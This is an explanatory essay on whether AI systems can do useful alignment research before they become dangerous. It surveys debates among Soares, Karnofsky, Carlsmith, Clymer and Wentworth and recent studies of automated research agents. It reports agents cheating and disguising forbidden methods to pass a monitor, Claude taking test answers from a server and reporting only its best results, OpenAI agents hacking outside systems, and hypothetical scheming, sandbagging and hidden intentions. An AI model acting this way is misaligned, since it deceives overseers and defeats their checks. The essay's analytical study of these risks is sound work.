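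At first the model can imitate Alice by copying simple habits, such as going on to the next artificial neuron when she finishes examining one. But once she has examined them all, she has to decide what to do with the results, and nothing she has done before shows what comes next. Soares expects one of two outcomes. The model may act aimlessly, perhaps examining the first neuron again, in which case it is useless. Or it may have learned the habits that help people decide what to do next, which include looking for obstacles, keeping options open, and asking what they are really trying to do and why. Karnofsky calls this last habit "reflection".

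Reflection is risky because a person who asks why they wanted a certain research result may decide that they never cared about the larger goal. Soares thinks it is hard to separate changing a research plan to fit one's goals from changing the goals themselves. He also expects that in unfamiliar situations, useful habits will survive better than good behaviour. A model that is bad at gaining resources will detect that it isn't gaining any and correct itself, but nothing similar corrects a flaw in its reluctance to do harm.

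One commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares* describes trying for several weeks to prove something about probability distributions and then realising it was false. The commenter next asked what the result had been for and how else to achieve that. An AI asked to make AIs accept correction might do the same if it found that the original definition of accepting correction was impossible to satisfy. If its aims differed slightly from its developers', it would tend to find a substitute that suited its own. The commenter still puts much less weight on this argument than Soares does, because this kind of reflection seems less central to research than finding ideas that work.

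Another commenter finds the argument implausible because few top scientists have done extensive philosophical self-examination, and most of them aren't crazy. A third replies that some are crazy enough that giving them absolute power would be disastrous. Top scientists are a good counterexample to the claim that all research needs deep reflection, but they are weaker evidence about a field that has no agreed methods yet, where people more often have to ask what they are trying to achieve.

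Karnofsky thinks Soares may be right but doubts it. He can imagine an AI that is stupid in many ways and hardly reflects, yet does alignment research of any quality. Carlsmith similarly argues that a field can have a long-term aim without every AI working in it having one. Developers could let an AI question its methods but make it check with a person whenever the project's purpose came into question. Soares answers that they can't turn reflection off, because it is part of how the AI makes progress beyond what it saw in training. If he is right, an AI that kept stopping to ask would leave the hardest part of the research to people.

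Soares was about 85% confident in his view, mostly, he said, from imagining in detail how such training would go. Karnofsky proposed an empirical test. He thinks Soares should change his mind if an AI trained by roughly the methods of the time becomes the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper while still being silly in important ways and showing little sign of reflection. The paper would have to address the problem seriously and go beyond what people already knew. Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often the lead authors of interesting papers in other sciences but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares accepted that such clear evidence might appear, but warned that he considers much of what passes for alignment research obviously hopeless.

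## What AI systems have so far done in alignment research

Karnofsky wanted to know whether an AI could be the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper while still being silly in important ways. Researchers have since given AI agents real alignment problems and left them to work for days at a time. The agents did well on problems where a computer could score the results, sometimes better than experienced people. On open questions, they did all the programming but wrote bad papers.

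### Ten failures that tests can measure

An early example is *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), in which an agent retrained models that were too ready to agree with users, showed political bias or fell for certain tricks. The agent made these failures less common with very little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026) later studied ten failures, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. As the title indicates, the result is limited to mitigating failures that are well characterized.

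The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, or obeying a harmful request that someone has disguised
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

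For each failure, the agents had to retrain a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. They posted their results on a shared forum so they could build on each other's work. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read their code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

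The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. If a method closed 81% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 54%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on one test and ignoring the rest. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

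According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a test hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced almost every failure under Petri, an automated auditor that generates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

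These are good results, and the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests. But the results depended on people writing several good tests for each failure. When agents worked on only one test, their methods didn't carry over to others. The agents also relied heavily on earlier research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published technique.

Chen and colleagues found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden method so that the monitor would approve it. None of the disguised methods reached the top three, and none of the methods reported in the paper involved cheating. The researchers warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitoring might not catch an agent that tried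 harder.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

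Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas once and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. This put them at a serious disadvantage, since failing to improve on even one test reduces the total score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general ability scored above zero. A researcher who saw that score and had another day to work might well have fixed the problem.

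The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, which makes it look better than it was. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high. The test the agents never saw partly protects against this, but the comparison with people used the tests the agents had practised on.

Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result, since Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of it.

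In 30 runs the agents started with a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well on average. This suggests that people don't need to propose the first method once they have chosen the problem and the tests. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because every agent had read the same survey of human research.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the methods the agents find. The agents' part is a contribution to alignment research and could save a safety team a lot of time, though people would still have to decide what the tests should measure.

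### Weaker models training stronger ones

Superintelligence would be more capable than the people supervising it, so some researchers study this kind of supervision by having a weak model stand in for the people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that automating this kind of research is already practical.

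Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects this study to the question of how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. The method the agents were looking for is relevant to that question, but the experimenters had the correct answers and could score every attempt, which nobody will be able to do for tasks that no human understands. Having answers also created an incentive to cheat, and Anthropic has since reported that Claude can cheat by taking test answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results.

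Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to what AI companies might do. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could do this only by writing training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

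The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its student. The models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and this two-point difference is a quarter of the recent gap between the best closed and open models. Petri was also the target in this experiment, whereas it was an independent test in the main experiments. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own alignment procedure, but that procedure presumably has to deal with many more than ten failures.

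All these figures come from researchers working at or with Anthropic and studying Anthropic's models. Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on small models, but repeating the one on Opus 4.8 requires the unreleased version.

The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If testing an idea took a week, the same equipment could test only one idea in the time it now takes to test 336. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

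### Open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 much less well-defined work. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, internet access, rented chips and $3,000 worth of model use. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the questions, and they graded the agents' results as they would any submission.

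One question, from staff at the AI Security Institute, was how the personalities that a language model can adopt are structured and how people can control them, which is fairly close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was trained for. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Programming did not hold the agents back. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software running the agents, give them another 24 hours and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

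The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own first ideas. But the agents tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Carlsmith's critic feared much the same of an AI scientist, that it would decide biology is messy and move on.

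The agents were also bad at using criticism. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and never started over. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, although it used its whole budget in just over two days. Even so, the study covered only two questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the agents were than people with the same deadline.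 Companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, which makes their results easier to compare. The model outscored experienced researchers when it had a score to improve, but it couldn't produce an acceptable paper when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. It could program well enough for both kinds of work. The score seems to have made up for the model's lack of judgement, because the model could use it to tell which of 150 attempts to build on.

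The authors easily saw that these papers were bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about errors that nobody notices. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next and assess its safety. They argue that even if no AI sabotages the work, the research might look convincing but contain a critical mistake, so people would fail to align the next system and believe they had succeeded.

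The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives four reasons why undetected mistakes may be a worse problem with AI researchers than with human ones. Training an AI to satisfy reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI mistakes may not look like human mistakes. An AI's solution may depend on arguments that people can't follow. And AI systems that share training data and parameters are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

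Chen and colleagues cite this argument to explain why their task is comparatively safe to automate, because tests chosen in advance determine whether a method works. But if people can hand over only work of that kind, they still have to do the rest of the work of aligning a much stronger system themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

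The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found from outside.

OpenAI measured all this itself. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and the figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI divides the work into phases such as designing, building and analysing, not into safety and capabilities, so the figures don't show how much alignment research the agents have done. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research.

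Anthropic published a different measure later that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure runs from AL0, for work done without AI, to AL5, for work AI does entirely by itself. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

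The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure of 26% for the share of its internal AI research and development led by Claude. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because both were Claude models, the second might not correct the first if Claude tends to exaggerate what Claude did.

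The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. The percentage counts only tasks that reach AL4, so small improvements that moved many tasks up from AL3 could produce a large jump. The direction of change is believable because OpenAI reports something similar, but the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight.

Judging by computing power, most of this work wasn't safety research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training large models, so its share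 of people's time may be larger. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that AI is speeding up safety research much more than other research, as someone who believes safety is already behind would want.

### How dangerous the useful systems were

These studies offer the most direct evidence so far on whether AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Judging this requires comparing each system's research with what its developer or an outside evaluator found about its ability to do harm.

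| System | Research it did | Evidence about its dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Found ways for weak models to train strong ones | Completed half of a simulated network attack on average; METR disputed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reduced ten failures in small models, but failed on two open questions | Anthropic released it to the public, and Fable 5 drops to about its level when classifiers block a request |
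| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reduced the same ten failures in an early Opus 4.8 | Slightly lower general ability than Opus 4.8, which is only indirect evidence |
| OpenAI's research agents | Well-defined tasks, with no separate count for alignment | Agents hacked outside systems in July; OpenAI found that Astra might have critical cyber ability |

The evidence is best for Opus 4.6, the model used for the weak-to-strong agents. On average, it got halfway through the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research by its models to be very low.

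METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it, though METR didn't find that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before doing all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it can't settle the matter for Opus 4.8.

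The evidence about Opus 4.8 is less direct. Anthropic released it but held back Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 falls back to roughly the level of Opus 4.8 when a request is blocked. This suggests that Anthropic considers that level acceptable, though the company is judging its own product. Chen and colleagues checked whether their agents cheated, but their case for safety concerns the task they chose, not what Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 could do if told to cause harm.

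At OpenAI, useful research and dangerous ability appeared at about the same time. The post announcing the research intern also reports that OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber ability and restricted where its researchers could run it. OpenAI's post doesn't say which models completed the research tasks, so the intern may have been a less dangerous model than Astra. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the growing dangers at the same time and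 called for companies to slow down.

AI probably became useful for well-specified alignment work before it became dangerous. Opus 4.6 helped with a real alignment problem when it could get only halfway through an attack on a network with no defenders. This is the best evidence yet that a limited AI can do useful alignment research, provided that better methods for measurable problems make a material difference to the field. They should count if the threshold is when AI starts to save researchers a lot of work, but not for someone like Yudkowsky, who wants help that would make a much stronger system safe.

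For open-ended research, the dangerous hacking ability seems to have come first. Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack in April, while Opus 4.8 failed at both open questions in the tests published that summer. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. One of those might already have been good enough at the research, but it would also have been very good at hacking. Nobody has demonstrated a model that can do open-ended alignment research and is no better than Opus 4.6 at breaking into computers.

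Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, including the one that would make it useful for research on other AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues therefore couldn't test it as the research agent, and an outside safety team faces the same restriction.

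## What remains of the plan if the useful systems are dangerous

If open-ended alignment research requires an AI that could cause a catastrophe, developers could no longer rely on the AI being unable to cause one. They would have to rely on it being disposed not to try, even if someone ordered it to. Nobody yet has a dependable way to give an AI that disposition, and finding one is much of what people want the AI's help with.

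### Whether the plan is circular

Critics conclude that the plan is circular, because developers need an aligned AI to do alignment research and need the research to build an aligned AI. Rogero used this argument when he said that anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need its help.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that the solutions people discuss for solving alignment directly tend to involve understanding far more about intelligence and how to build it. They say scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years. They think an AI that could finish that work would be clever enough to be strategic and deceptive, and that its makers probably couldn't tell its honest solutions from traps. A review, *IABIED paradigm confusion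 and overconfidence*, disputes the claim of slow progress and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to think within MIRI's framework.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the ability required, the research AI would be capable enough to be dangerous, but people might still be able to give it a good disposition. The plan is circular only if aligning the research AI takes as much knowledge as aligning a superintelligence.

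Compilers present a similar puzzle, because programmers usually write them in languages that themselves need a compiler. This causes no trouble in practice, since the earliest compilers were simple enough to write by hand and each helped people build a better one. But in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could secretly add a back door to every later compiler built with it, even though the later compilers' source code showed no sign of it. Starting with a simple system can avoid this circularity, but a hidden fault in that system can persist in every later one.

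### Aligning a weaker AI first

In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed starting small, with an AI aligned just enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it would work faster and could try many ideas at once. It wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it wouldn't have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. Carlsmith's version is more demanding because it has to match top experts.

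In 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years by first building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Yudkowsky and Soares say the team collapsed after researchers became concerned about negligence at OpenAI. But *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* finds much the same idea in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in plans that Clymer and other researchers wrote independently.

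The reply to the charge of circularity makes four claims:

1. An alignment MVP is no harder to align than a superintelligence.
2. It is so much easier to align that people can manage it in time.
3. It can then help to align a more capable successor, which can help to align the next.
4. This leads to a safe superintelligence before anyone builds an unsafe one.

The claim that an MVP is no harder to align than a superintelligence is almost true by definition, because people who could build an aligned superintelligence could ask it to do the research. Carlsmith infers that aligning a superintelligence with an MVP's help must be possible whenever aligning one directly is, and may be possible even when aligning one directly isn't. He also points out that nobody expects humans to build superintelligence without help from earlier AIs, so it would be odd to assume that they must align it without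 help.

It is much harder to say whether an MVP is sufficiently easier to align. Developers can compare its work with that of human experts, and they have a better chance of surviving their mistakes with it. Yudkowsky thinks the serious trouble starts too early for these advantages to help. In the comments on another of Clymer's posts, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he says that nobody could train an AI to play him successfully without it becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level starts to reflect on itself. This is close to Soares's argument about reflection. Clymer accepts that such an AI might be dangerous by default, but thinks people can study how to prevent it. He considers this most of the problem humans have to solve, so his plan leaves them with a smaller alignment problem that may still be very hard.

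Clymer illustrates the chain of successors with simulations of Yudkowsky. Developers would build an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. That AI would create one that can do six months of his work, and so on until a simulation could do decades of his work. Each simulation would only have to judge a successor slightly more capable than itself.

It takes about 12 doublings to get from three months of work to a thousand years. If each doubling requires a new successor, each successor has a 95% chance of being as trustworthy as the AI that made it, and the chances are independent, the whole chain has a 54% chance of staying trustworthy. At 99% a step, the chance is 89%. Clymer answers that errors needn't pile up, because the simulations would look for them and correct them, though he admits he doesn't know whether they would succeed. They can correct their errors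 only if they still want what Yudkowsky wants and can notice when they have drifted.

Yudkowsky compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on until somebody with an IQ of 140 is running a government honestly. Clymer agreed that the humans at the beginning couldn't control the systems at the end. The humans would have to trust those systems, and he thinks trust, unlike control, could pass from one system to the next.

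Clymer had suggested that several three-month simulations could together do six months' work. Another participant objected that some problems have to be solved in order, so adding people doesn't make them go faster. They said a research organisation called Ought had tried roughly the same approach and it hadn't worked at all. Clymer replied that his scheme was an illustration and probably a very inefficient one. He expects developers to train AIs mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then a little on tasks that are harder to check.

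Leike himself warned that a system very like the MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment, which would make it harder to finish before anyone builds an unsafe superintelligence. Empirical alignment research spends most of its time on the same work as other machine-learning research, so by the time AI contributes much to alignment, it may already be automating the rest of the field. He expected that to happen anyway and thought an MVP wouldn't change the overall pace. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay is more worried, because companies can judge their progress in capabilities by revenue, and later perhaps by the world's output of chips and electricity, and can recover from most failures, while progress in alignment depends on fallible human judgement. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

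### Hiring an expert nobody can judge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the main obstacle would be the people instructing the AI. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't do it and can't get the client to see why. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment to an AI to be like the client, not knowing what they need, what to ask for, or even which requests make sense.

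In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model continues the text with whatever would probably follow such a question on the internet. A researcher looks inside the model, finds no sign of deception and reports this to a manager, who decides to trust the answer. The model hasn't lied, but its answer has nothing to do with whether the action is a good idea.

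The client may also choose the wrong expert. Someone with no taste can't reliably hire a good designer, and Wentworth thinks someone who doesn't understand alignment can't reliably train an AI to think like an expert in it. Worse, the client may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Developers usually improve a product by finding and fixing its faults, which doesn't work for faults they don't notice.

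This argument is much weaker when people can check the results of the work. Patients can sensibly hire a surgeon because they can find out how the surgeon's earlier operations went, and most will know whether their own was a success. People can also see the results when an AI runs experiments on present models. The argument is strongest for the last and most abstract part of alignment research, because nobody has a record of successfully aligned superintelligences to consult, and a failure might leave no one to learn from it.

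The trial by Kirgis and colleagues partly supports Wentworth, because the people who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same two questions. A manager who had never worked on either question might have accepted both papers.

In a review printed below the post, another researcher replies that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who had fully solved alignment would be no better at persuading others than someone with a wrong solution, which the reviewer doesn't believe. The reviewer grants that an AI could also learn to explain its work well, but asks how anyone would know that this carries over to alignment research, where the people being taught can't test what they have learned. A reckless company might also follow reckless advice from its own AI.

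Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more. Even partial knowledge helps, because a manager who has thought about dangers other than deception is more likely to notice the mistake in Wentworth's example. His argument is more a reason for people to keep doing alignment research themselves than an objection to using AI, and it applies especially to the difficult parts that only a more capable AI might solve. A company that cut its human research now because it expected AI to take over that work soon would become less able to spot mistakes in what the AI produced.

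### Telling good research from bad

Leike hoped that people could benefit from the AI's speed by picking the best of 100 ideas, or even the best of a million. This works only if people can judge the ideas well. Suppose one idea in 10,000 has a serious flaw but looks better to reviewers than any sound idea. A batch of 100 would have about a 1% chance of containing such an idea, but a batch of a million would contain about 100 of them, so reviewers would almost certainly pick a flawed one. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that developers can keep asking for new ideas until the ideas are too complicated for them to find the flaws.

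Leike answers that if people can't judge alignment proposals even with help from an AI, they won't recognise a good one from a human either. This is true, so weak judgement is a problem for human research too, but that doesn't make the plan any safer. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that people judge one another's proposals badly, even with years to think and nobody trying to fool them, and they take this as a reason not to build superintelligence at all.

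Yudkowsky's test case is Open Philanthropy. He imagines that in 2020 it wanted to use an AI to check whether its forecast of AGI around 2050 was groundless. It could train the AI only on its own material, and whenever it held an essay contest to invite criticism, the judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than they thought. An AI trained to please those judges would learn to reassure them. Yudkowsky asks what trick would produce an AI with better opinions than the people who grade its work.

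Clymer would train the AI to imitate how reasonable people change their minds, not to repeat their present conclusions. If it responds to new evidence as sensibly as the best people do, he expects that its conclusions after long thought would be about as good as theirs. This helps if the judges can recognise good reasoning that leads to conclusions they dislike, but judges who prefer reassuring essays might also prefer reassuring reasoning. Developers could reduce that problem by testing the AI on old questions, giving it only the evidence people had at the time and comparing its forecasts with what happened.

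Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating whatever produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. People use both kinds of evidence when they read a colleague's research, since they usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. They know much less about how an AI produced its work, so they have to check the work itself more carefully.

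AI could help people judge alignment research by breaking the work into smaller pieces or by debating its merits in front of a human judge. Carlsmith thinks this help probably has a limit. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, however many AIs debated it for them. But to get an alignment MVP, people only have to judge research of the quality that top human experts produce, which should be considerably easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

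Researchers can also study how well an AI's work on easy problems predicts its work on hard ones. If they can grade physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train an AI on the easiest problems and test it on the next level. Success there gives them some reason to trust it on problems they can't grade, but very little if the AI understands the test and is waiting to misbehave on problems that nobody can check.

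Carlsmith takes some comfort from companies' commercial reasons to get better at this, but warns that the solutions may come too late and that the stakes are different. A company can try again after a flawed idea ruins a training run, but it may not get another chance if a flawed argument convinces it that a dangerous system is safe.

### When the AI may be working against people

The AI considered so far makes honest mistakes or tries too hard to please. A scheming AI would hide its aims and act strategically to gain power. Carlsmith compares checking such an AI's work to reviewing an employee's code, where a review may catch most careless errors but miss one that the employee deliberately hid. Scientists have a good record of finding mistakes in one another's work, but they have rarely had to do so when colleagues were trying to make the whole project fail.

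A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back good research it could do, which is known as *sandbagging*. Better checking helps much more against sabotage than against sandbagging, because reviewers can reject bad work but can't see results the AI never wrote down. The provability oracle had the same weakness. Anthropic considers both threats worth addressing soon, because models that could automate much of AI research would also take on the first independent alignment projects that people's safety depends on.

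In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If developers build the first alignment MVP in much the same way, it may not scheme either. Carlsmith also questions whether an AI needs to know much about its own situation to do alignment research. OpenAI's agents have since hacked outside systems. This is alarming, but it doesn't show that they were scheming, because an agent may break rules to finish a task without planning to gain power. Carlsmith's argument also weakens as training changes, because it depends on the MVP being similar to the 2025 models.

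Clymer hopes that researchers could detect a simulated Yudkowsky thinking that it should behave well now and betray people later. A participant in the discussion asked what the researchers would do after detecting this. Training the AI not to have such thoughts would probably teach it to hide them, as Baker and colleagues found with cheating. Clymer suggested using one detection method to check whether training against another had worked. The participant replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the scheming or only the sign of it.

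A separate method of detecting scheming helps, though less than one might hope. Suppose developers think it equally likely that their training removed the scheming and that it merely hid it. The method they trained against now finds nothing 95% of the time if the scheming is gone and 90% of the time if it is hidden, so finding nothing raises their confidence that it is gone only from 50% to 51%. If a separate method also finds nothing 95% of the time when the scheming is gone, but only 40% of the time when it is hidden, the same result would raise their confidence to 70%. But if they keep changing the training until the AI passes the separate method too, they select for AIs that pass it, and that method gradually becomes as weak as the one they trained against.

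Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would be even this careful. They imagine a young AI that regularly tells its operators it will betray them when it matures. The company blames "AI alarmists" for contaminating the training data and trains the AI to stop talking about it. The story is hypothetical, but it illustrates that a warning helps only if somebody believes it and either knows how to fix the cause or is willing to stop.

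Some researchers propose using even untrusted AIs for alignment work, under safeguards that limit the harm they can do. Carlsmith thinks this idea should scare people, and he would accept it only as a temporary measure.

The plan can still work if one condition fails. If an AI is honestly doing its best, its work may be useful even where people can't check all of it. If it is scheming but people can check a result thoroughly, they can still use that result, although they may not get the AI's best work. If people can neither trust the AI nor check its research, they get nothing they can safely use. This is most likely with conceptual research.

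### How long a useful and safe period could last

AI systems may still become useful for a given kind of research some time before they become dangerous. METR's *time horizon* gives a rough way to picture how long that period might be. It measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Suppose an AI becomes useful when its horizon reaches 40 hours, about a working week, and dangerous when it reaches 167 hours, about a working month. The number of doublings between them is

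log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. The last column of the table shows how much AI would have to speed up alignment research to fit five years of ordinary progress into the period.

| Doubling time | Length of the period | Speedup needed for five years of progress |
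|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6 months | 10 times |
| 4 months | 8 months | 7 times |
| 7 months | 14 months | 4 times |

In the earlier example where supervision took a tenth of the time, a tenfold speedup required AIs to do all the work. So at the fastest rate, the period would be long enough only if the AI needed hardly any human labour. The useful AI might also speed up AI research. If the doubling time halved as soon as the AI arrived, six months would become three.

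Both thresholds are invented, and small changes to them matter a lot. If AI became useful at 150 hours instead of 40, the period would last about two weeks at the fastest rate. If it became useful only at 200 hours, there would be no such period. The five years of research is also a guess, and the true figure could be two or fifty.

More basically, task length doesn't measure danger. An AI might find a catastrophic flaw in a computer system in a few hours, or spend months on harmless mathematics. METR found that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and Anthropic already considered the model too good at hacking to release. AI may therefore have become dangerous in this way before reaching the 40-hour mark.

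METR also said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so even if 40 and 167 hours were the right thresholds, nobody could confidently tell when a model had passed either.

### Making more time

Slowing AI development would proportionally lengthen the period when AI is useful for alignment research but not yet dangerous. If companies progressed half as fast, six months would become a year, and speeding up research fivefold would be enough to complete the five years of work in that time. But if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, there is no such period to lengthen. Slowing down would then give human researchers more time, but no safe AI to help with the hardest work. Carlsmith thinks restraint would remain extremely important even with an alignment MVP, because doing years of automated research during a sudden rise in AI ability would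 be very dangerous.

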